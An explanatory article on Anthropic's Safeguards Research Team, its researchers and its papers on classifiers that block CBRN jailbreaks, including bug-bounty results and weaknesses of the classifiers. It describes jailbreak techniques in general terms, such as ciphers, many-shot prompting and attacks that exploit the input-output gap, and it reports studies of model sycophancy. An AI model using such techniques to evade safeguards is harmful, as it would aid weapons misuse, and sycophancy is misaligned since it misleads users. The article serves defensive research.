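# Key researchers of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and their published work

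## The team, its researchers and the problem they work on

The Safeguards Research Team is a group at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Anthropic announced the team in 2025. It studies how to stop people from misusing such models, especially to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its best-known papers describe classifiers that monitor a model's conversations and cut off dangerous answers. Six researchers appear repeatedly on these and related papers: Jesse Mu, Jerry Wei, Meg Tong, Alwin Peng, Erik Jones and Hoagy Cunningham. Mrinank Sharma led the team until he resigned in February 2026, and Ethan Perez and Jan Leike supervised or advised parts of the work.

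### Jailbreaks, classifiers and red teaming

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the training is imperfect. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get help it should refuse to give. Some jailbreaks rely on role-play, some escalate slowly over many turns, and others hide the request in a code.

Many of these tricks work on some questions but not others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term universal jailbreak for a prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields detailed, specific answers. Such a strategy effectively removes the model's safeguards.

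They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works only occasionally would not give enough help to the people they worry about most. With CBRN weapons, the main worry is uplift, in which a model raises someone without scientific training to something like expert level. That person cannot check whether an answer is right, so the answers have to be reliable. Making a weapon also takes many steps, so the model has to help with nearly all of them, and its help has to be more specific than textbook generalities.

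Sharma and colleagues explain the point with a simple model of a process whose steps are independent and equally hard. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The model is only an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. The argument also applies to novices rather than experts. An expert who lacks a single step needs only one good answer, and a defense against universal jailbreaks may not prevent that.

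Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. Its third tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), covers CBRN misuse. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic quotes the policy as requiring measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" those capabilities. The first classifier paper was part of the work to meet that requirement.

A classifier here is a model that scores text as harmful or harmless. It reads the guarded model's input, output, or both, and if the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or stops the answer partway. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate (the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer) and the refusal rate (the share of traffic that the system blocks). On ordinary traffic, most refusals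 are false alarms.

Developers could instead train the guarded model on the attacks that got through. Sharma and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but the improvement did not reliably generalize, for example from plain text to code. With a classifier, developers can also update the defense against a new threat without retraining the guarded model. In Sharma and colleagues' system, a language model generates the classifier's training data from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

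Red teaming means authorized attempts to break a safeguard in order to find its weaknesses. People do much of this work, and Anthropic has paid outsiders for it through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that an American and a British government body tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found a range of vulnerabilities both before and after deployment. In automated red teaming, a language model writes the attacks. All of these methods can prove that a safeguard fails, but not that it holds. How much evidence a search provides when it finds nothing depends on who searched, for how long and for what reward.

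### The team since 2025

Anthropic announced the team in a short post on its Alignment Science Blog, *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team* (2025), which gives no day or month. Crypto News Navigator, a cryptocurrency news site and so a weak source on this, dates the launch to February 2025. That date is plausible because, according to the post, the team followed the release of Constitutional Classifiers, a paper published at the end of January.

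The post lists three aims: robustness to jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and monitoring for both misuse by people and misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from what the developers intend. It names Sharma as leader and four of the six researchers, Jones, Peng, Tong and Wei, as members. The others listed are Scott Goodfriend, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Ted Sumers and Giulio Zhou.

Mu and Cunningham are missing from that list, although both co-wrote the first Constitutional Classifiers paper and Mu is a joint first author. Their absence means little, because the paper has more than forty authors under the single affiliation "Safeguards Research Team, Anthropic", and most of them are not on the list either. Authorship is therefore poor evidence of whether someone is on the team.

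The team worked between Alignment Science, Anthropic's alignment research group, and the broader Safeguards organization, which builds the deployment infrastructure and safety mechanisms and maintains the user policies. Anthropic expected the researchers to get quick feedback from Safeguards on whether their methods worked in production. The team seems to have formally belonged to Alignment Science. In an August 2025 job advertisement, Anthropic describes a "Robustness Team" inside Alignment Science that works on jailbreak robustness, automated red teaming, monitoring and threat modeling. This is probably the Safeguards Research Team under another name, because its work closely matches that team's aims, though Anthropic does not make the connection in the advertisement.

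Sharma joined Anthropic after a doctorate at Oxford, where he worked partly on Bayesian models of how well public-health measures slowed COVID-19. He announced his resignation on X on February 9, 2026, as NDTV reported, about a month after the second classifier paper. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, reported that he was leaving after two years and wanted work that better reflected his values. Some commentators suspected that he resigned over a compromise on safety, but NDTV presents this as their interpretation of his letter, which it found "rather cryptic".

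There is no public record of a successor. The work has continued under several names. Zhu, an Anthropic researcher, lists his team as "Deployment Robustness" on a homepage that includes publications from spring 2026. *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, an Anthropic job advertisement that was online in April 2026, describes a new team that prototypes ways to detect misuse and strengthen safeguards before handing them to production teams. The advertisement doesn't name a leader or mention Sharma's group, so calling either team the group's successor would be a guess.

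### The six researchers

Tong and Peng both came through MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Tong's MATS project was about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five leading AI assistants and found sycophancy in all five. They also examined a possible cause, the human ratings that developers use to train such assistants. Raters more often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over truth. Perez was the last author, so three people central to the later classifier work were already publishing together in 2023. Tong co-wrote a 2024 study of classifiers built on a model's internal features and was later second author of *Constitutional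 Classifiers*. The 2025 team list is the latest public record of Tong's position.

Peng began *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) during MATS and published it while at Anthropic. The paper assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through, and studies how to block a whole class of them after seeing only a few examples. Peng then worked on both generations of Constitutional Classifiers. The January 2026 paper lists Anthropic as every author's employer, and no later source documents Peng's position.

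Wei had also worked on sycophancy at Google. According to *Jerry Wei Research Resume*, Wei studied computer science at Stanford from September 2021 to December 2022 without finishing the degree, became a student researcher at Google Brain, and then worked on the post-training of Google DeepMind's Gemini models before joining Anthropic in April 2024. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), with Wei as first author, describes a way to reduce sycophancy by adding training examples in which a user's stated opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true, so that the model learns to judge the claim and ignore the opinion. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) measures factuality by having a language model split a long answer into separate factual statements and check each one with a search engine.

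The sycophancy paper has the clearer link to later work, because Constitutional Classifiers also learn from synthetic data and Wei helped build the pipelines that generate it. Wei's résumé lists Wei as a member of technical staff in "Alignment Science / Safeguards Research", but its newest entry is from 2025. Wei was still publishing with Anthropic colleagues in May 2026, as Zhu lists a paper from that month, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, with Wei as last author.

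Jones has the longest record of work on failures that nobody thought to test for. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science from Stanford, followed by doctoral study at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt, according to *Erik Jones*, a Future of Life Institute fellowship page from his student days. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) specify a bad behavior and have an algorithm search for a prompt that produces it, whereas auditors usually write test prompts and examine the outputs. For a model f, the task is to find a prompt x and an output o that maximize a score φ(x, o), subject to f(x) = o. The score encodes the behavior, and might be high when the prompt is harmless and the output is toxic.

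This search is hard because text is discrete, so it can't be adjusted in the small continuous steps that ordinary optimization depends on, and because very few pairs of prompt and output qualify. Their algorithm, ARCA, addresses this by optimizing the prompt and the output jointly. It found derogatory completions about celebrities, French prompts that the model continued in English, and prompts that led the model to produce a particular person's name. At Anthropic, Jones continued to study unexpected behavior by forecasting how often rare failures will occur once a model is in wide use.

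He has also studied what happens when several models work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Jones and others which showed that an adversary can combine individually safe models to carry out a misuse task that none of them can reliably do alone. This is a problem for any safeguard that monitors one model at a time, including classifiers.

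*Aligning AI Teams*, with Jones as last author, is about misalignment and involves no attacker. In one experiment, the researchers asked for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but the data provided made it impossible to do both. A team of nine agents running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model built programs whose detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than that of programs built by a single agent on the same model. With two weaker models, the gap was five points or less. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent kept to its own module and often none tested the whole program. Appointing one agent as safety lead and having the coordinator write a safety specification closed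 the gap. The paper, dated November 2026, lists Jones at Anthropic, the most recently documented post for any of the six researchers.

Mu's background is in natural language processing. According to Mu's homepage, Mu has a bachelor's degree from Boston College, a master's from Cambridge and a 2023 doctorate from Stanford, under Noah Goodman. When a long instruction recurs in every request, a language model takes computing time and space to process it again. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) train a model to compress the instruction into a few "gist" tokens, which it can store and reuse. During training, they stop the model from looking back at the original instruction after the gist tokens, so it has to put whatever it will need into them.

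Mu moved to safeguards in 2024, co-writing *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and a study of classifiers as a defense in a single domain, bomb-making. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* covers attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The classifier study, which Sharma and Perez also worked on, was a small-scale forerunner of Constitutional Classifiers. Mu's undated homepage lists the position as member of technical staff at Anthropic, and no more recent source documents it.

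Cunningham came from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), with Cunningham as first author, trains a small auxiliary network to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are easier for people to interpret than the activations of single neurons. This work is closely related to safeguards because activations that carry readable information about a conversation can also reveal that it has turned harmful. By 2025 Cunningham was building classifiers from model internals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) uses linear probes, which are classifiers that read the guarded model's own activations and need very little compute. Cunningham led the probe methodology, and the paper is the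 latest evidence of Cunningham's post at Anthropic.

### Perez, Leike and the supervision of the work

Perez advised on this research and also helped plan and carry it out. According to the paper's contribution statement, he scoped the project with Sharma, Tong, Mu and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and supervised its first stages with support from Samuel Bowman. He also worked with Sharma, Tong, Mu and Goodfriend to develop the automated red-teaming pipelines. Sharma supervised the later stages, and both men are credited with advising the paper. Perez was also first author of *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), which Sharma and colleagues cite for automated red teaming, and he has led research on adversarial robustness at Anthropic.

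By 2026, more people shared the supervision. Cunningham and colleagues credit Sharma, Perez and Wei with supervising the second paper, and Sharma wrote most of its text. Wei, who was one of several people training classifiers for the first paper, was both a lead researcher and a supervisor on the second.

Leike was less directly involved. He joined Anthropic in 2024 to lead alignment research, after co-leading the superalignment team at OpenAI, and his group at Anthropic included the Safeguards Research Team. On the first paper he supported Sharma's supervision and helped with the framing, and on the second he and Kaplan gave "high-level guidance".

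## Rapid response and the first Constitutional Classifiers, 2024 to 2025

### Rapid response

By late 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest jailbreak defenses within hours of their release. Peng and colleagues therefore studied how to quickly repair a defense using a few examples of a new jailbreak, instead of trying to build a defense that never fails.

Training a classifier normally takes more than a few examples. Jailbreak proliferation generates more by having a language model summarize the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and write new prompts that apply that strategy to other harmful requests. Unlike automated red teaming, which searches for new kinds of attack, proliferation produces variants of an attack that has already worked.

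Peng and colleagues compared five defenses that learn from these prompts. Guard fine-tuning worked best. It retrains an input guard, which is a small classifier that checks each prompt before the main model answers it. The training set combines the observed and proliferated jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts. The researchers then adjusted the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. The other defenses match prompts against text patterns, run a simple classifier on numerical representations of them, show the guard the most similar known attacks, or append a reminder to the user's prompt.

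The researchers tested six attack strategies on three guarded models, GPT-4o and two smaller models with downloadable weights. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that the defense had not seen, such as one using a different cipher. With one example per strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Text patterns also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants.

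Proliferation accounted for much of the gain. With guard fine-tuning, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was about 12% without proliferation and about 1.3% after 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy. Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, which probably made the increase look smaller than it would be on other prompts.

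Rapid response works only if someone notices the successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can detect them afterwards, for example through human review or automated checks too slow to run during a conversation. The user already has the answer by then, which may be tolerable when misuse takes a long series of answers, because the developer can block the jailbreak before the user has them all. The researchers warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer can directly cause great harm.

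### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Sharma and colleagues use one classifier to screen the user's input and another to screen the model's output, so an attack has to get past both, as well as the model's own training to refuse.

The process starts with the constitution. For chemical weapons, its harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, and its harmless ones include household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The list of content to let through also contains unrelated topics, even harmful ones such as phishing, so that the classifiers learn to block only chemical weapons. Adding training data generated from this list improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless questions can run at a stricter threshold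 without too many false alarms.

Next, a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes questions covering all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another language model removes any refusals. The researchers then augment the data, using software to translate and paraphrase the text, rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. They also add harmless material from contractors, which contains no conversations from Anthropic's users.

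Automated red teaming can supply more examples. A model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlines an attack that may run over several turns, and fills in the outline. Many attacks that seemed to succeed did not produce an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer it produced overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer.

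The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to label the whole input as harmful or harmless by predicting the next words. It blocks attempts to set up a secret code with the model, because the output classifier receives only the answer and might not be able to decode it.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

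In training, each complete answer has a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier makes an estimate pₜ after every token t, and training minimizes

L = λ · L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ).

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

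The simplest choice for pₜ is sₜ, the classifier's score at that token, which makes training stable. In use, however, a single high score ends the answer, so what matters is the highest score so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning. The researchers therefore blend the two:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ).

They raise ω steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

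An output classifier could still stop a harmful answer too late. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 outputs from attacks on their later system and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 of them, about 1.2%, the user would already have seen harmful information.

### Who did what

Peng led the rapid response work as first author, writing with Julian Michael, Henry Sleight, Perez and Sharma. All six researchers except Jones co-wrote the Constitutional Classifiers paper, and its contribution statement lists a specific role for each. The paper cites *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which Jones co-wrote with Perez, Sharma and others.

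Tong and Wei helped design and build the synthetic data pipelines. Wei, Mu, Peng and Cunningham helped lead classifier training, and Wei, Peng and Tong helped lead the experiments and analysis. Tong and Mu worked on automated red teaming. Tong and Euan Ong wrote the library of jailbreak transformations that the team used to augment the training data and test the classifiers. Tong, Mu, Peng and Cunningham worked on the automated evaluations.

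Mu and Scott Goodfriend deployed the classifiers for the outside red teamers and set up their access to the model. Ong led the analysis of the results.

### The prototype and the bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems in different ways, and the results for one do not apply to the other. Outside red teamers attacked the prototype, which covered CBRN weapons in general. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model, and part of its training data came from automated red teaming.

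Anthropic publicly advertised a bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. The researchers invited 405 people, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. From usage logs and a survey, Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in their abstract is the low end of that range. The estimate may be too high because it relies on hours that participants reported themselves.

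Participants tried to get answers to ten questions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric of details that helpful-only models usually provide. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an average helpful-only answer. For most of the program, participants found out which answers had passed and could resubmit once. A real attacker without scientific training would not get such feedback.

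None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. When the researchers required answers to be as detailed as a helpful-only model's, no report passed more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six across all their reports. One report first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

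The scores probably overstate how much useful help the participants got. Many reworded a question until it sounded harmless and got a general answer, or drew out very long answers that matched the rubric because of their length. But participants needed only half the detail to be paid, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

A more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, making it impractical to deploy. Such a strict system will stop many attacks just because it blocks so much. The bounty is therefore good evidence that classifiers can make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but weak evidence that they can do so at an acceptable refusal rate.

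The researchers reran a random tenth of the bounty prompts to find out how much each component contributed. The attack success rate was about 16% on a helpful-only model and 14% on a model with ordinary safety training. It fell to 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate was low even without classifiers, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions, so even an unguarded model would not answer the original ones.

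### The later system and its automated tests

The later system had the narrower task of blocking help with chemical weapons. Its classifiers were based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To reduce false alarms, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless content and recalibrated the thresholds. They left out the data from automated red teaming because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories.

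The researchers tested this system on synthetic jailbreak prompts that combined known techniques with some from internal red teaming. They held out 5,681 prompts whose techniques did not appear in the augmented training data. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and no single technique worked on all ten target questions.

The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

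The classifiers would affect people with chemistry questions more. In user conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6% of queries, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They blocked about 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% in the easier MMLU test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

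The participants in the bug bounty never attacked this system. Automated tests are good for comparing defenses because they use the same prompts for each one, but they include only attacks that the designers know or can generate. A person can study what a system blocks and adapt. The researchers also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same attacks they tested on, which would make the result look slightly better than it should.

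### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. The setup was similar in purpose to the later system, but Anthropic does not state that the classifiers were identical. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, and an automated grader showed them whether each answer was good enough.

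In an update to their announcement, Sharma and colleagues count 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The 339 include only people who got past the first question, so more may have tried. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days, and one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline universal jailbreak that involved feeding the model parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

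Challenge participants found a universal jailbreak within a week of the announcement, with less total effort than people had spent on the prototype. However, they got faster feedback than the prototype's testers, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in real use it could have patched them.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each winner spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. After answering seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so a strategy that worked on most questions did not automatically work on the next.

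Anthropic also found that the jailbroken answers usually contained less detail than the helpful-only ones. Anthropic calls the gap consistent, but on one of the eight questions the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores do not show how good the answers could have become.

### Classifiers in the May 2025 safeguards

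In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under the ASL-3 standard, with classifiers monitoring inputs and outputs in real time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes applying the standard as a precaution, because the company had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to require it. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

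Anthropic deployed different classifiers from the ones people had attacked in the bounty and the challenge. They were smaller and had to cause fewer false alarms than those in the challenge, and Anthropic warns that they might be less robust. In automated tests before release, they blocked 99.7% of jailbreak attempts on a set of biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system.

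Anthropic combined the classifiers with rapid response. Slower classifiers examine conversations afterwards, outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a bug bounty pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. An early version of this bounty ran before the release. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), participants then attacked the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. These measures are meant to provide the after-the-fact detection that Peng and colleagues had assumed.

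Anthropic also tested proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red teaming, which it split in half by date. After training on variants of the earlier half, the classifiers let through 0.53% of attacks in the later half, down from 11%. This test was more realistic than the original paper's because the attacks came from people trying to beat a classifier. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deployment could take days. Training on the variants also raised the false alarm rate on advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

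Anthropic tested whether a working jailbreak would help a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but none in biology, to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also had a helpful-only model, and eight had the guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did no better than the search-only group. The trial was small and tested only one jailbreak. It shows that a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and still be of little use, but Anthropic cautions against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

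Anthropic predicted that, with the classifiers in place, highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It said the new measures were not intended to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions.

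## Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026

The first Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's input and the model's output separately, so they could miss harm that is visible only when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues aimed to fix this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which they released in January 2026 and published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They also wanted a defense that used little enough compute to run on all of Claude's traffic.

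Attacks that exploit the gap tend to make the model worse at its task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this by applying two attacks on the old classifiers to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The size of the difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

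### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier evaluates the model's answer together with the user's input. It first scores the input alone, as the old input classifier did. Then, as the model writes its answer, it scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the conversation so far. It stores its computations on the earlier text, which keeps the compute needed for repeated checks manageable.

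The researchers took an ordinary input classifier and ran it on the whole exchange, which required no new training method. The classifier was a Claude Haiku 3.5 model fine-tuned on synthetic data generated from a constitution covering CBRN weapons. The old design had used a model of that size only for the input and a smaller one for the output, so the change increased the compute the safeguards used by about 50%.

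Paid red teamers then attacked both designs. They had to get answers to eight CBRN questions. As in the earlier bounty, an answer passed if it earned at least half of an unguarded model's score. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions. Some systems received much more testing than others, so the researchers compare vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

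Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by about half. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

### The two-stage cascade

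To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. If the first stage costs c₁ per conversation, the second costs c₂, and a fraction f of conversations reaches the second stage, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂.

A flag from the first stage only triggers another check, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without the user seeing a refusal. It can therefore be a small, fairly inaccurate model, as long as it misses very few attacks.

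The first stage was an internal model that cost about a third as much to run as the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage, so the average cost per request was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second stage once. The first stage accounted for roughly 77% of that average.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold on its own, so adding the first stage accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.8.

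The risk of a cascade is that an attack that gets past the weaker classifier never reaches the better one. Red teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. But they needed less time on average to find one, about 33 hours.

### Linear probes

Most of the remaining computation was in the first stage, so the researchers looked for a replacement that needed less. Cunningham had already studied the main candidate with Peng and colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed using computations that the guarded model performs anyway. For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A separate classifier has to process the same text from scratch, whereas a linear probe takes the existing activations, multiplies each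 by a learned weight and adds up the results.

The researchers trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The best probes added almost no compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the guarded model. The researchers also retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier. This used somewhat more compute than the probes but performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the guarded model.

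The probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined the scores of individual tokens. A probe that averaged them over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long text. A probe that took the highest value of a moving average did much better. As the first stage of a cascade, it reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

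These tests used fixed prompts, some from people attacking other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

The 2025 probes read only the prompt. The 2026 version also has to follow the answer as it appears. At each token t it computes a raw score

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b,

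where ψₜ contains the activations from all the model's layers, and W and b are learned. A higher score means that harm is more likely. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then average the score over a window of the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M.

If scores weren't averaged across tokens, a single token with an unusually high score could stop a harmless answer. Averaging over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. The deployed classifier uses an exponential moving average instead, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

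Training the probe is complicated because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. If every token counts equally, the opening is labeled harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe does best in training by giving it a 50% probability of harm. Such a probe would score ordinary conversations too high and be slow to distinguish the dangerous ones. The probe should instead give the opening a low score and raise the score when harmful content appears.

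The researchers achieve this with a softmax-weighted loss:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Here y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, σ converts a score into a probability, and BCE is the same penalty as in the first paper. The weights wₜ add up to 1, and the highest-scoring tokens get most of the weight. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weight is concentrated on those tokens.

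In an invented example, a harmful conversation has three positions, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 4. With equal weights, the loss is about 2.7, almost all of it from the two harmless positions at the start. With softmax weights, the third position gets more than 99.9% of the weight and the loss is about 0.02, so training barely penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a conversation that stays harmless, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty.

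The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose attacks were not used in training. Using activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The loss function from the first paper gave worse results.

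A probe needs far less compute than a separate classifier. The researchers estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion.

A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which may slightly overstate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

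In *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool because attackers cannot easily manipulate a model's internal representations. That is plausible, but the paper does not test it separately. Its tests of the probe alone used fixed attacks, and the people who attacked the final system faced the probe and the classifier together.

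Google DeepMind independently published a very similar design in the same month, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026).

### Cost and refusals in the final system

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier based on Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The table gives Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' results for all four systems, with compute relative to the previous generation.

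| System | Guarded model | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
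| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold compute reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the previous generation. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

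The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from live Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The researchers ran the system as a shadow deployment, which scored real conversations without blocking any. Anthropic calls the result an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the first paper. That comparison is generous, because the earlier figure came from a small sample and a system with a narrower task. The researchers' own version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the more comparable drop is about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system, whose main advantage is that it uses less compute.

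### The evidence for robustness

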